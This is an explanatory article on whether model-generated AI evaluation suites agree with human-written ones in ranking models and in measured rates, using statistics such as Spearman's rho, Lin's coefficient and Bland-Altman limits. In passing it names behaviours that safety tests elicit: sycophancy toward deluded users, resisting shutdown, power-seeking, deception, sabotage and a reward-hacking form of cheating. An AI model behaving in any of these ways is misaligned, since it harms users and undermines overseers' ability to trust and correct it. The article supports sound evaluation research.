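# Rank agreement and rate agreement between generated and human-written AI evaluations

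## What are the two ways a generated test can agree with a human-written one?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. To evaluate a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a tester gives the model an input, then records and scores what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can repair a broken program, while others measure conduct, such as whether it goes along with a user who is plainly deluded or resists an attempt to shut it down.

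Writing these tests by hand takes researchers a lot of time, and language models now do part of the work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published tests for language models) from the proceedings of leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The benchmarks' creators handcrafted at least some of the items in 43.3% of them and used language models to generate some of the items in 31.2%. Anyone relying on a generated test will probably want to know whether it agrees with a human-written one. There are two ways it can agree, and a generated test can do very well in one and badly in the other.

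### Suites, rollouts and rates

An evaluation suite is a set of test items or scenarios that together measure one capability or behaviour. A rollout is one complete run of a model through one scenario. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and explains that one is rarely enough, because a model that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next. Testers therefore run many rollouts, and a judge, either a person or another language model, reads each transcript and decides whether the behaviour appeared. The behaviour rate is the share of rollouts in which it did. If a model flatters the user in 6 rollouts out of 50, its rate is 12%.

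Many safety suites are designed to provoke the behaviour, since waiting for it to appear by itself could take a very long time. The rate in such a suite is an elicitation rate, the share of rollouts in which the judge's score reaches a set threshold. An elicitation rate of 40% means that 40% of these attempts to make the model misbehave worked, not that it misbehaves in 40% of its conversations with the public.

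Bloom, for example, is an open-source tool that generates a suite of behavioural tests in four stages, each carried out by a language model (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The researcher supplies a "seed", a configuration file that describes the behaviour and can include example transcripts. One behaviour tested with Bloom is delusional sycophancy, in which a model plays along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse.

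1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any examples, and writes an account of what the test should measure, how the behaviour comes about and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. For delusional sycophancy, the user might believe that he talks to his pet by telepathy.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and makes up the results of any software tools, while the model under test replies. This goes on until the conversation reaches its maximum length or the behaviour appears.
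4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and a further model writes a report on the whole suite.

Gupta and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as a case of the behaviour. Their published suites have 100 rollouts each, so 30 such cases make an elicitation rate of 30%. That rate depends on choices such as the threshold, the examples in the seed and the model used to run Bloom (Claude Opus 4.1 handled every stage of the published benchmarks). The scenarios also change each time Bloom runs, even with the same seed, unless the researcher asks for fixed prompts. Gupta and colleagues therefore want anyone who cites a Bloom figure to cite the seed too.

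Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri, its tool for broader, more exploratory testing, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Petri Bloom*, lists the stages slightly differently, as initialization, understanding, ideation and evaluation.

### What people check when a model writes the test

Researchers used language models to write evaluations before Bloom. In 2022, Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* along with an Anthropic dataset on the risks of advanced AI. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 post from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research programme, describes that dataset. It has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the desire for power and the desire for survival. People wrote roughly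 a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. The model under test answers with a single letter, and its rate in a category is the share of its answers that match the behaviour being tested.

Crowd workers spot-checked the questions that the language models had written. A worker can read a question and tell whether it makes sense, whether it relates to power-seeking, and whether its answers are labeled correctly. These checks validated the questions but not the models' measured rates, because nobody can tell from reading a question how often a model will pick a given answer, or whether it would pick the power-seeking answer equally often on human-written questions.

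The dataset has human-written and model-written questions on the same subjects, so the 2024 post compared the rates directly. They differed by 14 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5 and by 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The widest gap was in power-seeking, where Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

The last pair of numbers may be misleading, because the post also reports that the power-seeking category's entire answer key was inverted, with the harmless answers labelled as power-seeking. If the 88% comes from an inverted key, the real figure on two-choice questions is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13 and reverses direction. The averages over all 16 categories depend less on this one fault, so they are better evidence. The inverted key also suggests that a spot check can miss a large error, even when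 it covers the items themselves.

People still usually contribute by checking individual items, and some of these checks are now quite thorough. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is a framework that generates safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Two annotators each rated 160 generated scenarios on whether the risk label was correct, the situation was realistic and the tools made sense, and 307 of their 320 judgments (95.9%) were passes. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines scenarios from Bloom and Petri with hand-written ones, and people reviewed every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit to the behaviour being tested before including it.

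Reviewing individual scenarios is worthwhile, but suites made entirely of good scenarios can still produce very different rates. Imagine a model that lies in 2% of rollouts under mild pressure and 50% under severe pressure. A suite with equal numbers of mild and severe scenarios gives a lying rate of 26%, while one with 95 mild scenarios for every 5 severe ones gives 4.4%. A reviewer could read every scenario in both suites and find nothing wrong, because the suites differ only in their mix of mild and severe scenarios.

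### The same order or the same rates

Validating more than the items in a generated suite requires running the same models on that suite and on a standard of comparison, called the reference, which is usually a suite that people wrote. The results can agree in two ways. Rank agreement means that both suites put the models in the same order. Rate agreement means that both give each model nearly the same rate.

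Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, make the same distinction for tests of capability. "Absolute performance" compares each method's score on generated data with its score on real data, while "relative performance" compares the rankings. They also argue that the ranking can be enough, since a practitioner choosing among several methods can use a generated test with quite wrong scores as long as the best method still ranks first.

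The two standards can give very different results. In an invented example, five models, A to E, take a human-written suite and two generated suites, X and Y.

| Model | Human-written suite | Suite X | Suite Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 24% | 7% |
| B | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| C | 6% | 32% | 5% |
| D | 7% | 36% | 4% |
| E | 40% | 83% | 40% |
| Mean error | – | 28 points | 1.6 points |

Suite X has perfect rank agreement because the models rank in the same order as on the reference, from A up to E. But every rate is far too high, by 28 points on average, and Model A's rate is six times its reference value.

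Suite Y is the opposite case. Its rates are off by only 1.6 points on average, and its rate for E is exactly right. But it ranks the first four models in reverse order, with A as the worst of the four and D as the best, so six of the ten pairs of models are in the wrong order.

Which suite is better depends on the question. For finding the model with the lowest rate, suite X is better. It gives the correct answer, A, while suite Y gives D, whose rate on the reference is three points higher than A's. For finding which models stay below 10%, suite Y is better, because it gives the right answer for all five. On suite X none of them stays below 10%, although four do on the reference.

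### Why one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the other

If every model's rate on the generated suite exactly equals its rate on the reference, the models must also rank in the same order on both. Two suites will hardly ever match exactly, though, and when the rates differ, whether the order holds depends on how large the errors are relative to the gaps between the models.

Suppose each model's rate on the generated suite is within *e* points of its rate on the reference. In the worst case, the lower of two models comes out *e* points too high and the higher one *e* points too low, which closes a gap of 2*e* points. So any two models more than 2*e* points apart on the reference will keep their order, but closer ones might not.

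In suite Y the largest error is 3 points, so any two models more than 6 points apart keep their order. Model E is 33 points above D and keeps its place. A, B, C and D are all within 3 points of one another, so even small errors are enough to reverse their order. How much this matters is debatable. If the reference has 100 rollouts per model, A and B differ by a single rollout, and their order may not be worth reproducing.

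Perfect rank agreement never guarantees rate agreement, because the models can keep the same order whether their rates are high or low. Any change that keeps higher rates higher preserves the ranking. For example, adding 20 points to every rate, doubling every rate, or squeezing all five rates between 91% and 95% in the same order doesn't change it.

It doesn't preserve the ratios between the models' rates either. E's rate is nearly six times D's on the human-written suite, but only a little over twice D's on suite X. A reader who relied on suite X would get the order right but badly underestimate how much higher E's rate is.

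### The human-written suite is a sample too

The errors in the table are errors only relative to the human-written suite, which is itself a set of scenarios that somebody chose. Bean and colleagues describe the items in any benchmark as "a sample from a much larger conceptual set of possible items", and people often draw that sample casually. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets already at hand.

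Their example of the harm comes from mathematics. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American competition. People wrote all of these questions, and they chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because contestants can't use a calculator. A model's score on the questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers.

The problem is harder for behaviour, because there is usually no answer key. Gupta and colleagues write of an "absence of ground truth", meaning that nobody generally knows how common a behaviour is in a given model. They also regard direct comparisons between Bloom's figures and existing benchmarks as unreliable, since the scenarios are unlikely to have the same distribution and models are sensitive to context. If they are right, the 28-point gap between suite X and the human-written suite is ambiguous. X's rates may be too high, or the people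 who wrote the reference may have thought mostly of mild situations, which would make its low rates the misleading ones. Behaviour in real use would be a more meaningful reference for some purposes, but it is much harder to observe.

Close agreement can also mislead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can return the same score repeatedly while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover. Two suites could likewise agree while missing the same things, and this may well happen if the generator took its examples from the human-written suite.

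The 2024 post on model-written questions ran into this problem. A newer language model wrote the questions afresh, and the gap between human-written and model-written rates fell to 2 or 3 points, but only when the model was told to write about topics extracted from the human-written questions. Those instructions were removed for the final datasets, even though this gave up the close match, because the human-written questions didn't necessarily cover everything the datasets were meant to test.

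## How is each kind of agreement measured, and how much can a few models prove?

Rank agreement and rate agreement are measured with different statistics. The invented suites X (right order, inflated rates) and Y (nearly right rates, wrong order) show how these statistics behave. In the formulas below, *h* is a model's rate on the human-written suite, *g* is its rate on the generated suite, and *n* is the number of models.

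### Measuring agreement in order

Spearman's rho compares ranks. Rank the models from lowest to highest on each suite, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On suite X every *d* is 0, so rho is 1. On suite Y, models A and D each move three places, B and C each move one, and E stays where it is. The squares add up to 20, so rho is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

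Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. A pair is concordant if both suites put the two models in the same order and discordant if they don't. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

All ten pairs are concordant on suite X, so tau is 1. On suite Y, only the four pairs that include E are concordant, so tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Tau is easier to explain than rho because a tau of 0.6 means that the two suites rank 80% of the pairs in the same order.

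Kendall's W handles several rankings at once. Add up each model's ranks over all *m* rankings, and let *S* be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are the same and 0 if every model has the same total. For the human-written suite, X and Y together, the totals are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15, so *S* is 50 and W is 0.56. W can't go below zero, and random rankings give a W of 1/*m* on average, which is 0.33 here, so 0.56 shows less agreement than it seems to. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks and got a W of 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so their result is no evidence of a common order.

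### Measuring agreement in rates

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of *g* − *h*, ignoring its sign. It was 28 points for suite X and 1.6 points for suite Y.

Maheshwari and colleagues use the mean squared performance difference instead:

MSPD = Σ(g − h)² / n

Squaring gives large errors more weight, but it also changes the units, so a reader needs to take the square root of the MSPD to get a typical error in points. The scores run from 0 to 1, so a point is 0.01. An MSPD of 0.01 therefore means a typical error of 10 points, not 1. Even an MSPD that rounds to 0.00 could mean a typical error of 7 points, since the square root of 0.005 is about 0.07. Suite X has an MSPD of 0.086, or a typical error of 29 points, and suite Y has an MSPD of 0.0004, or 2 points.

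Neither number shows whether the generated suite is always too high or sometimes high and sometimes low. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed a method that does. Take the difference *g* − *h* for each model, find the mean difference *d̄* (the bias) and the standard deviation *s* of the differences, and compute the limits of agreement:

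d̄ − 1.96s to d̄ + 1.96s

About 95% of differences should fall between these limits if the differences follow a normal distribution. Suite X has a bias of 28.2 points and limits of 10.7 and 45.7. Suite Y has no bias and limits of −4.4 and 4.4. Whether a difference of 4.4 points is acceptable depends on the use, and Bland and Altman recommend deciding on an acceptable difference before collecting the data.

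Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each difference against the mean of the two measurements, because the errors may grow with the rate being measured. On suite X the errors grow from 20 points for A to 43 for E. When errors grow in proportion to the rate, Bland and Altman take logarithms first, so that the limits of agreement become ratios. This would only partly help with suite X, because its rate is six times the reference for A but about twice the reference for E.

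Ratios are often the better measure for rare behaviours. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, define what they call the symmetric multiplicative error as

max(g/h, h/g)

so that a forecast twice the true rate and a forecast half the true rate both have an error of 2. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating that they call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation and found 35.2. In percentage points the error is 0.03, which looks like nothing, but the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

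A ratio doesn't work as an error measure when one of the rates is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore replace *K* cases in *N* rollouts with (K + ½)/(N + 1), a correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. If a model has 0 hits in 100 on one suite and 3 in 100 on the other, the smoothed rates are 0.5/101 and 3.5/101, and the error is 7. With 0 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000, the percentages are the same but the error is 61. When one count is zero, the smoothed error depends heavily on the number of rollouts, so anyone who reports it should give the counts too.

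Lin's concordance coefficient puts agreement in rates on a scale from −1 to 1. Lin introduced it in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) as a measure of how closely pairs of readings follow the 45-degree line, on which both readings are equal. NCSS's *Lin’s Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, a software manual, gives the sample formula, which in the notation used here is

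2s(g,h) / (s²(g) + s²(h) + (ḡ − h̄)²)

where *s(g,h)* is the covariance of the two sets of rates, *s²* is a variance, and *ḡ* and *h̄* are the two means. The coefficient is 0.41 for suite X and 0.99 for suite Y.

### Why a high correlation is not agreement

Lin's coefficient is Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, multiplied by a penalty for deviating from the 45-degree line. Many researchers report *r* alone, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, not necessarily the 45-degree one. It is 0.99 for both suites, although X gets every rate badly wrong and Y gets most of the order wrong.

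A line fits the five points almost perfectly because Model E lies so far above the other four that they look like a tight cluster, and the line runs from that cluster to E. The last column of this table shows the results without Model E.

| Measure | Suite X | Suite Y | Suite Y without E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.99 | 0.99 | −1 |
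| Lin's coefficient | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Mean absolute error | 28.2 points | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Root of the mean squared difference | 29.3 points | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Limits of agreement | 10.7 to 45.7 points | −4.4 to 4.4 points | −5.1 to 5.1 points |
| Largest multiplicative error | 6 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Removing a single model lowers both Pearson's *r* and Lin's coefficient from 0.99 to −1 but hardly changes the errors in points. Unlike Pearson's *r*, Lin's coefficient reflects the inflated rates of suite X, but it also depends on how widely the models differ. The errors in points and the ratios are therefore safer to report, and they are easier to understand.

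Forty years ago, Bland and Altman objected that many medical studies give the correlation coefficient as an indicator of agreement, and wrote, "It is no such thing." They compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people correlated at 0.94, but the limits of agreement showed that the small meter might read anywhere from 80 litres a minute below the large one to 76 above it. Most readings were between 250 and 650, and Bland and Altman considered differences that large unacceptable for clinical use.

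Two of their arguments apply directly to generated suites. First, if two instruments agree perfectly, doubling every reading on one of them ruins the agreement but leaves the correlation at 1. Second, the correlation depends on how widely readings vary across the people in the sample. It was 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres a minute, 0.90 for people above, and 0.94 for everyone together, although the meters agreed no better across the whole group than within each part.

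Reporting both rank agreement and score agreement can also help locate a problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares three judge models by Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on absolute scores, and by Spearman's rho, which measures agreement on rank. A low alpha with a high rho would have meant that the judges ranked the answers similarly but some scored more strictly. On the metrics with poor agreement, the two numbers were nearly the same, so differences in strictness can't be the whole explanation. The same two measures could show whether a generated suite only gives lower scores than its reference or ranks the models differently.

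### Agreement across what?

A study of generated suites can choose the pairs of scores for a correlation in several ways. It can compare many models on one behaviour, compare many behaviours within one model, or pool every combination. Each choice tests a different claim, and a study can find a high correlation with one and a very low correlation with another.

In this invented example, each cell gives the rate on the human-written suite and then the rate on the generated suite.

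| | Flattery | Deception | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60%, 70% | 10%, 14% | 1%, 3% |
| Model Q | 65%, 65% | 12%, 12% | 2%, 2% |
| Model R | 70%, 60% | 14%, 10% | 3%, 1% |

The generated suite reverses the order of the models in each column, so rho is −1 for all three behaviours. It puts the behaviours in the right order in each row, so rho is 1 for all three models. Pearson's *r* across all nine cells is 0.98, because flattery is common and sabotage is rare on both suites, and these differences are far larger than the differences between models. The 0.98 would mislead someone choosing the safest of the three models, since the generated suite identifies the wrong model as safest for every behaviour.

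The pooled correlation is evidence that the generated suite can distinguish common behaviours from rare ones, which might be just what someone needs when deciding where to look for problems. It's very weak evidence about models, though, so a paper should specify which list of pairs its correlation covers.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of behaviour category and model release. The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking comes from the same study. Both results are possible because some categories are many times more common than others, and that spread alone would probably produce a high correlation. They also report the error for each category, which is much more useful for judging a single forecast.

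### Which models and which reference

The spread between models has the same effect on a smaller scale. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) studies how researchers validate new benchmarks by correlating them with established ones, which it calls benchmark agreement testing. It uses results from over 40 benchmarks, with a cutoff of January 2024. The models are therefore old, but the problems it found are statistical and still apply.

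Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less on groups of neighbours in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh model, than on groups chosen at random, particularly when the groups are small. They also remark that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models. Two benchmarks can therefore separate strong models from weak ones equally well and still disagree about which strong model is best. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting agreement at several levels of detail, for example over groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

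Later papers have repeatedly encountered this problem. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic rankings become much worse when the models perform similarly. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Kendall's tau both with and without the weak models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), which tests whether a small selection of items can replace a full benchmark, measures how far apart two models need to be before the small benchmark reliably agrees with the full one, with 80% agreement as the default threshold. This minimum gap is perhaps more useful than a correlation, because a reader can use it to decide which comparisons to trust.

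A benchmark can also give all models similar scores. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tests 21 models as judges, and their scores span 13.5 points on one benchmark and 60.4 on another. On the first, small differences in score lead to large changes in rank. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth there and nineteenth on the second. The benchmarks also test somewhat different skills, so the narrow range of scores isn't the only cause.

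High correlations are common among capability benchmarks, so finding another one proves little. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* compares 32 models on 89 benchmarks and describes the correlations in performance as uniformly high. Even when correlations are high overall, the order of the models can change from one benchmark to another. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounts for 95% of the variation in scores. Yet when two benchmarks that both test vulnerability scoring rank the same ten models, the tau between the rankings is only 0.29, and on identifying attackers it is 0.24. The benchmarks extract and score answers by different rules, which may explain much of the disagreement.

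The choice of reference matters just as much. Perlitz and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, with two benchmarks that researchers regard as testing similar abilities. Its tau was 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. Someone validating AlpacaEval could therefore have reported strong or mediocre agreement, depending on which one they chose. Perlitz and colleagues suggest comparing a new benchmark with the models' average win rates across several suitable references. Combined with better choices of models and statistic, this cut the standard deviation of their agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.10.

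The format of the reference suite further complicates comparisons of safety suites. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks both used a judge model was a better predictor of how well their rankings agreed than whether they tested the same concept. A generated suite and a human-written suite might therefore agree partly because both use judge models. A generated suite that uses a judge might also disagree with a good multiple-choice reference only because their formats differ.

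### How much a few models can prove

Running every model on two suites is expensive, so it's tempting to compare only four or five models. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a generated suite that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the reference. That is 4.2%, just under the conventional 5% threshold, and it's the lowest probability possible with four models. With three models the chance is 1 in 6, so even a perfect match couldn't pass the usual test. Suite X's perfect order over five models had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random, which is decent evidence that its order isn't random.

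It isn't evidence that the order is nearly perfect in general, over other models that the tester might have picked. An interval for rho gives an idea of how uncertain that is. The usual method converts rho to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

whose standard error is about 1.03/√(n − 3), then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts back. These are the 95% intervals for three observed values.

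| Observed rho | 5 models | 8 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.89 to 0.89 | −0.72 to 0.72 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.96 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.97 |

The approximation is rough with five models, and it fails when the observed rho is exactly 1, because *z* is then infinite. Even so, it shows that a rho of 0.8 over five models is compatible with anything from no agreement to almost perfect agreement. A random order of five models gives a rho of 0.8 or more in 8 cases out of 120. Suite Y's rho of 0 is just as uninformative, so five models can't prove that a suite gets the order wrong in general either.

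Limits of agreement are also uncertain with so few models. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as about √(3s²/n). For suite X, with five models, that is 6.9 points, so the 95% interval around each limit extends 19 points either way. The bias of 28 points is clearly real, but the estimates of the limits around it are very imprecise.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range available. They found that with few models, the tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models were selected. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows their advice with fifteen models, and puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Fifteen models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, as the paper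 claims, but not good agreement from very good.

Even these figures assume that the models are independent draws, and they rarely are. Sixteen models from four developers' families may behave more like four or five separate models, because models in the same family share training data and methods. Desai and colleagues allow for this with a cluster bootstrap. They repeatedly draw whole model families at random, recompute the correlation each time, and use the spread of the results as the interval. This interval is usually wider than one that treats every model as separate. Many researchers skip such checks. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests in their comparisons.

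### Ties and small counts

Safety suites have a special difficulty, which is that many models may never show the behaviour. Suppose eight models take both suites, and the same five score 0% on each. Those five form ten tied pairs with no order to compare. A version of Kendall's statistic called tau-b corrects for ties by leaving tied pairs out of the denominator:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

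Here *P* is the number of pairs, and *T₁* and *T₂* are the numbers of tied pairs on the two suites. Suppose the generated suite exactly reverses the order of the three models that show the behaviour. There are 28 pairs, 10 of them tied. The 15 pairs that match a zero with a non-zero are concordant and the other 3 are discordant, so tau-b is 12/18 = 0.67. This looks fairly high, but only because the two suites agree on which models show the behaviour at all.

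Ties at 100% cause the same problem, and if every model has the same rate on one suite, rank correlation is undefined. To screen for saturation, Desai and colleagues measured the normalized gap between the best model and the median model, and dropped four benchmarks where it was below 0.05. A similar screen would be sensible before reporting rank agreement on a safety suite, as would reporting how many models aren't tied.

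Models tied at zero may not have the same true rate either, because each observed rate is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. The Wilson interval, which Li and colleagues also use, is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For 0 hits in 100 rollouts, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. For 5 hits in 100, it runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the true rate could be less than half the observed rate or more than double it. The four lower models in the example, at 4% to 7%, all fall inside that range. With 50 hits in 1,000 rollouts, the interval narrows to 3.8%–6.5%.

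These intervals assume independent rollouts. If the 100 rollouts are ten runs of each of ten scenarios, and a scenario tends to trigger the behaviour every time or never, the intervals understate the uncertainty. Adding scenarios would reduce that uncertainty much more than running the same ones again.

### The noise ceiling

Every rate contains noise, so we can't expect a generated suite to match the reference perfectly. A fair comparison requires knowing how well the reference matches itself, a level called the noise ceiling. Bland and Altman note that if an old method of medical measurement gives varying readings on the same patient, even a perfect new method won't agree with it. When they measured the same people twice with the same meter, the expected 95% range of differences was 43 litres a minute for the large meter and 56 for the small one. A good part of the disagreement between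 the two meters therefore came from variation in each meter's own readings.

The example with five models shows how much sampling noise can limit agreement. Suppose the human-written column gives the models' true rates, and a tester runs that suite twice with 100 independent rollouts per model each time. The two runs would differ by about 3 points on average. Suite Y differs from the reference by 1.6 points, less than the usual difference between two runs of the reference itself. Noise can also change the order of the lower-rate models. Model A, at 4%, would come out above model B, at 5%, in about 30% of runs. Noise could therefore easily explain suite Y's reversed order, but it could not explain suite X's error of 28 points.

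To estimate the ceiling from real data, a researcher can divide the scenarios of the human-written suite into two random halves, compute each model's rate on each half, and measure the agreement between them, repeating this over many random splits. Each half has only half the scenarios, so the result is too pessimistic for the full suite. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts a correlation *r* between halves to

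2r / (1 + r)

so a correlation of 0.70 between halves predicts about 0.82 between two full suites of the same kind. If the generated suite is equally reliable, 0.82 is roughly the most it could be expected to reach, and an observed correlation of 0.78 would be very good. The formula is exact only for Pearson's *r* and is an approximation for ranks. It's also important to use the same models for the ceiling and for the comparison, since an outlier like model E inflates both.

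Splitting the suite captures noise from both the choice of scenarios and the randomness of the rollouts. Rerunning identical items captures only the randomness, which doesn't disappear. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a task has several legitimate answers and the scorer requires an exact match with one answer drawn at random, the scores from two independent runs must correlate at less than 1.

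Repeating somebody else's test introduces differences in set-up. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, a large earlier benchmark study, on 14 benchmarks that both had run. The mean rho was 0.74 on ten of them and 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples that showed models how to format their answers and Desai's didn't. Only three models appeared in both studies, so without ties, rho on each benchmark can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The 0.74 is therefore a very rough ceiling on rank agreement, but the drop to 0.25 suggests that prompt format alone can greatly reduce agreement.

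A more demanding check is to measure how well two human-written suites agree when different people wrote them. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same concept mostly agree for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations vary widely and are often near or below zero. Because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things, they don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad. A generated bias suite with a rho of 0.4 against one human-written suite might agree with it as well as most human-written suites do.

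Perlitz and colleagues build this comparison into their test. They collect the agreement scores of many other benchmarks with the same reference, and count a new benchmark as agreeing if its score is no more than one standard deviation below the average of those scores. This is better than a fixed cutoff such as 0.8, especially because they found that Pearson's *r* is usually about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. But if existing safety suites barely agree with the reference, a generated suite that measures something else entirely could pass, so the reference's split-half ceiling is worth reporting alongside the test result.

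## Do synthetic capability benchmarks reproduce rankings, scores or both?

Generated and human-written tests are easiest to compare on capability benchmarks, because most of the questions have right answers and researchers have already written large reference sets by hand. As is usually claimed, a generated benchmark often ranks models in the same order as a human-written one but gives them different scores. Some generated benchmarks instead nearly match the scores but get the order wrong, and these exceptions help explain when to trust the order.

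### Six models on six datasets

Maheshwari and colleagues made this claim in 2024, after measuring both rank agreement and rate agreement on the same data. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of three families (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral). Each model generated its own version of each dataset from a task description and a few real examples. Each model also answered the real items and the items generated by all six models. Each dataset had 200 test items.

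The six datasets cover three tasks. In intent detection, a model identifies what a user wants, choosing from 7 intents in the SNIPS dataset and 17 in ATIS, which is about air travel. In text similarity, it rates how alike two headlines or two tweets are. In named-entity recognition, it marks the names in a text about literature or politics and labels each one with the kind of thing it refers to.

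Most of the scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the right answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The table uses scores averaged over the six generators and gives typical errors in points, converted from the squared differences.

| Dataset and score | Typical error | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, F1 | under 7 points | 0.94 |
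| ATIS, F1 | about 24 points | 0.94 |
| Headlines, correlation with human ratings | about 20 points | 0.83 |
| Tweets, correlation with human ratings | about 17 points | 0.83 |
| Literature, F1 for exact names | under 7 points | 0.77 |
| Literature, F1 for partly matching names | under 7 points | 0.60 |
| Politics, F1 for exact names | about 14 points | 0.71 |
| Politics, F1 for partly matching names | about 14 points | 0.20 |
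| Politics, F1 for the type of name | about 14 points | 0.94 |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that synthetic data predicts relative performance well and absolute performance poorly. On ATIS, the scores are off by about 24 points, but only two adjacent models swap places in the ranking of six (rho = 0.94). The text similarity results also fit this pattern. On SNIPS, synthetic data predicts both the scores and the ranking well.

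Named-entity recognition is an exception, because scores on the literature texts agree more closely than on ATIS but the rankings agree less. The politics texts have the lowest rho, 0.20, with a range of 0.09 to 0.71 for single generators. But their scores are also off by about 14 points, so the literature texts are the better example of close scores with poor rankings.

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to the task's complexity, since a model has to find several names in each text instead of giving one answer. That may be right, but it doesn't easily explain the results on the politics texts. With the same models and the same generated texts, rho was 0.94 when names were scored by type and 0.20 when they were scored by partial match. If the six models' scores were close together for partial matches and far apart for type, small errors would change the partial-match ranking but not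 the type ranking.

The differences in rho between tasks could also be due to chance. With six models, the 95% interval around a rho of 0.20 runs from about −0.75 to 0.88, and a random order gives a rho of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. Six models are therefore too few to rank the tasks by how well synthetic data works for them.

### Knowledge questions written from documents

Writing a correct question from a textbook or an encyclopedia is much easier for a generator than answering one from memory, because the source contains the answer. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that generates questions from documents. It splits the documents into passages and has several models write questions, each with a quotation that supports the answer. It then discards questions whose quotations don't match the source and merges near-duplicates.

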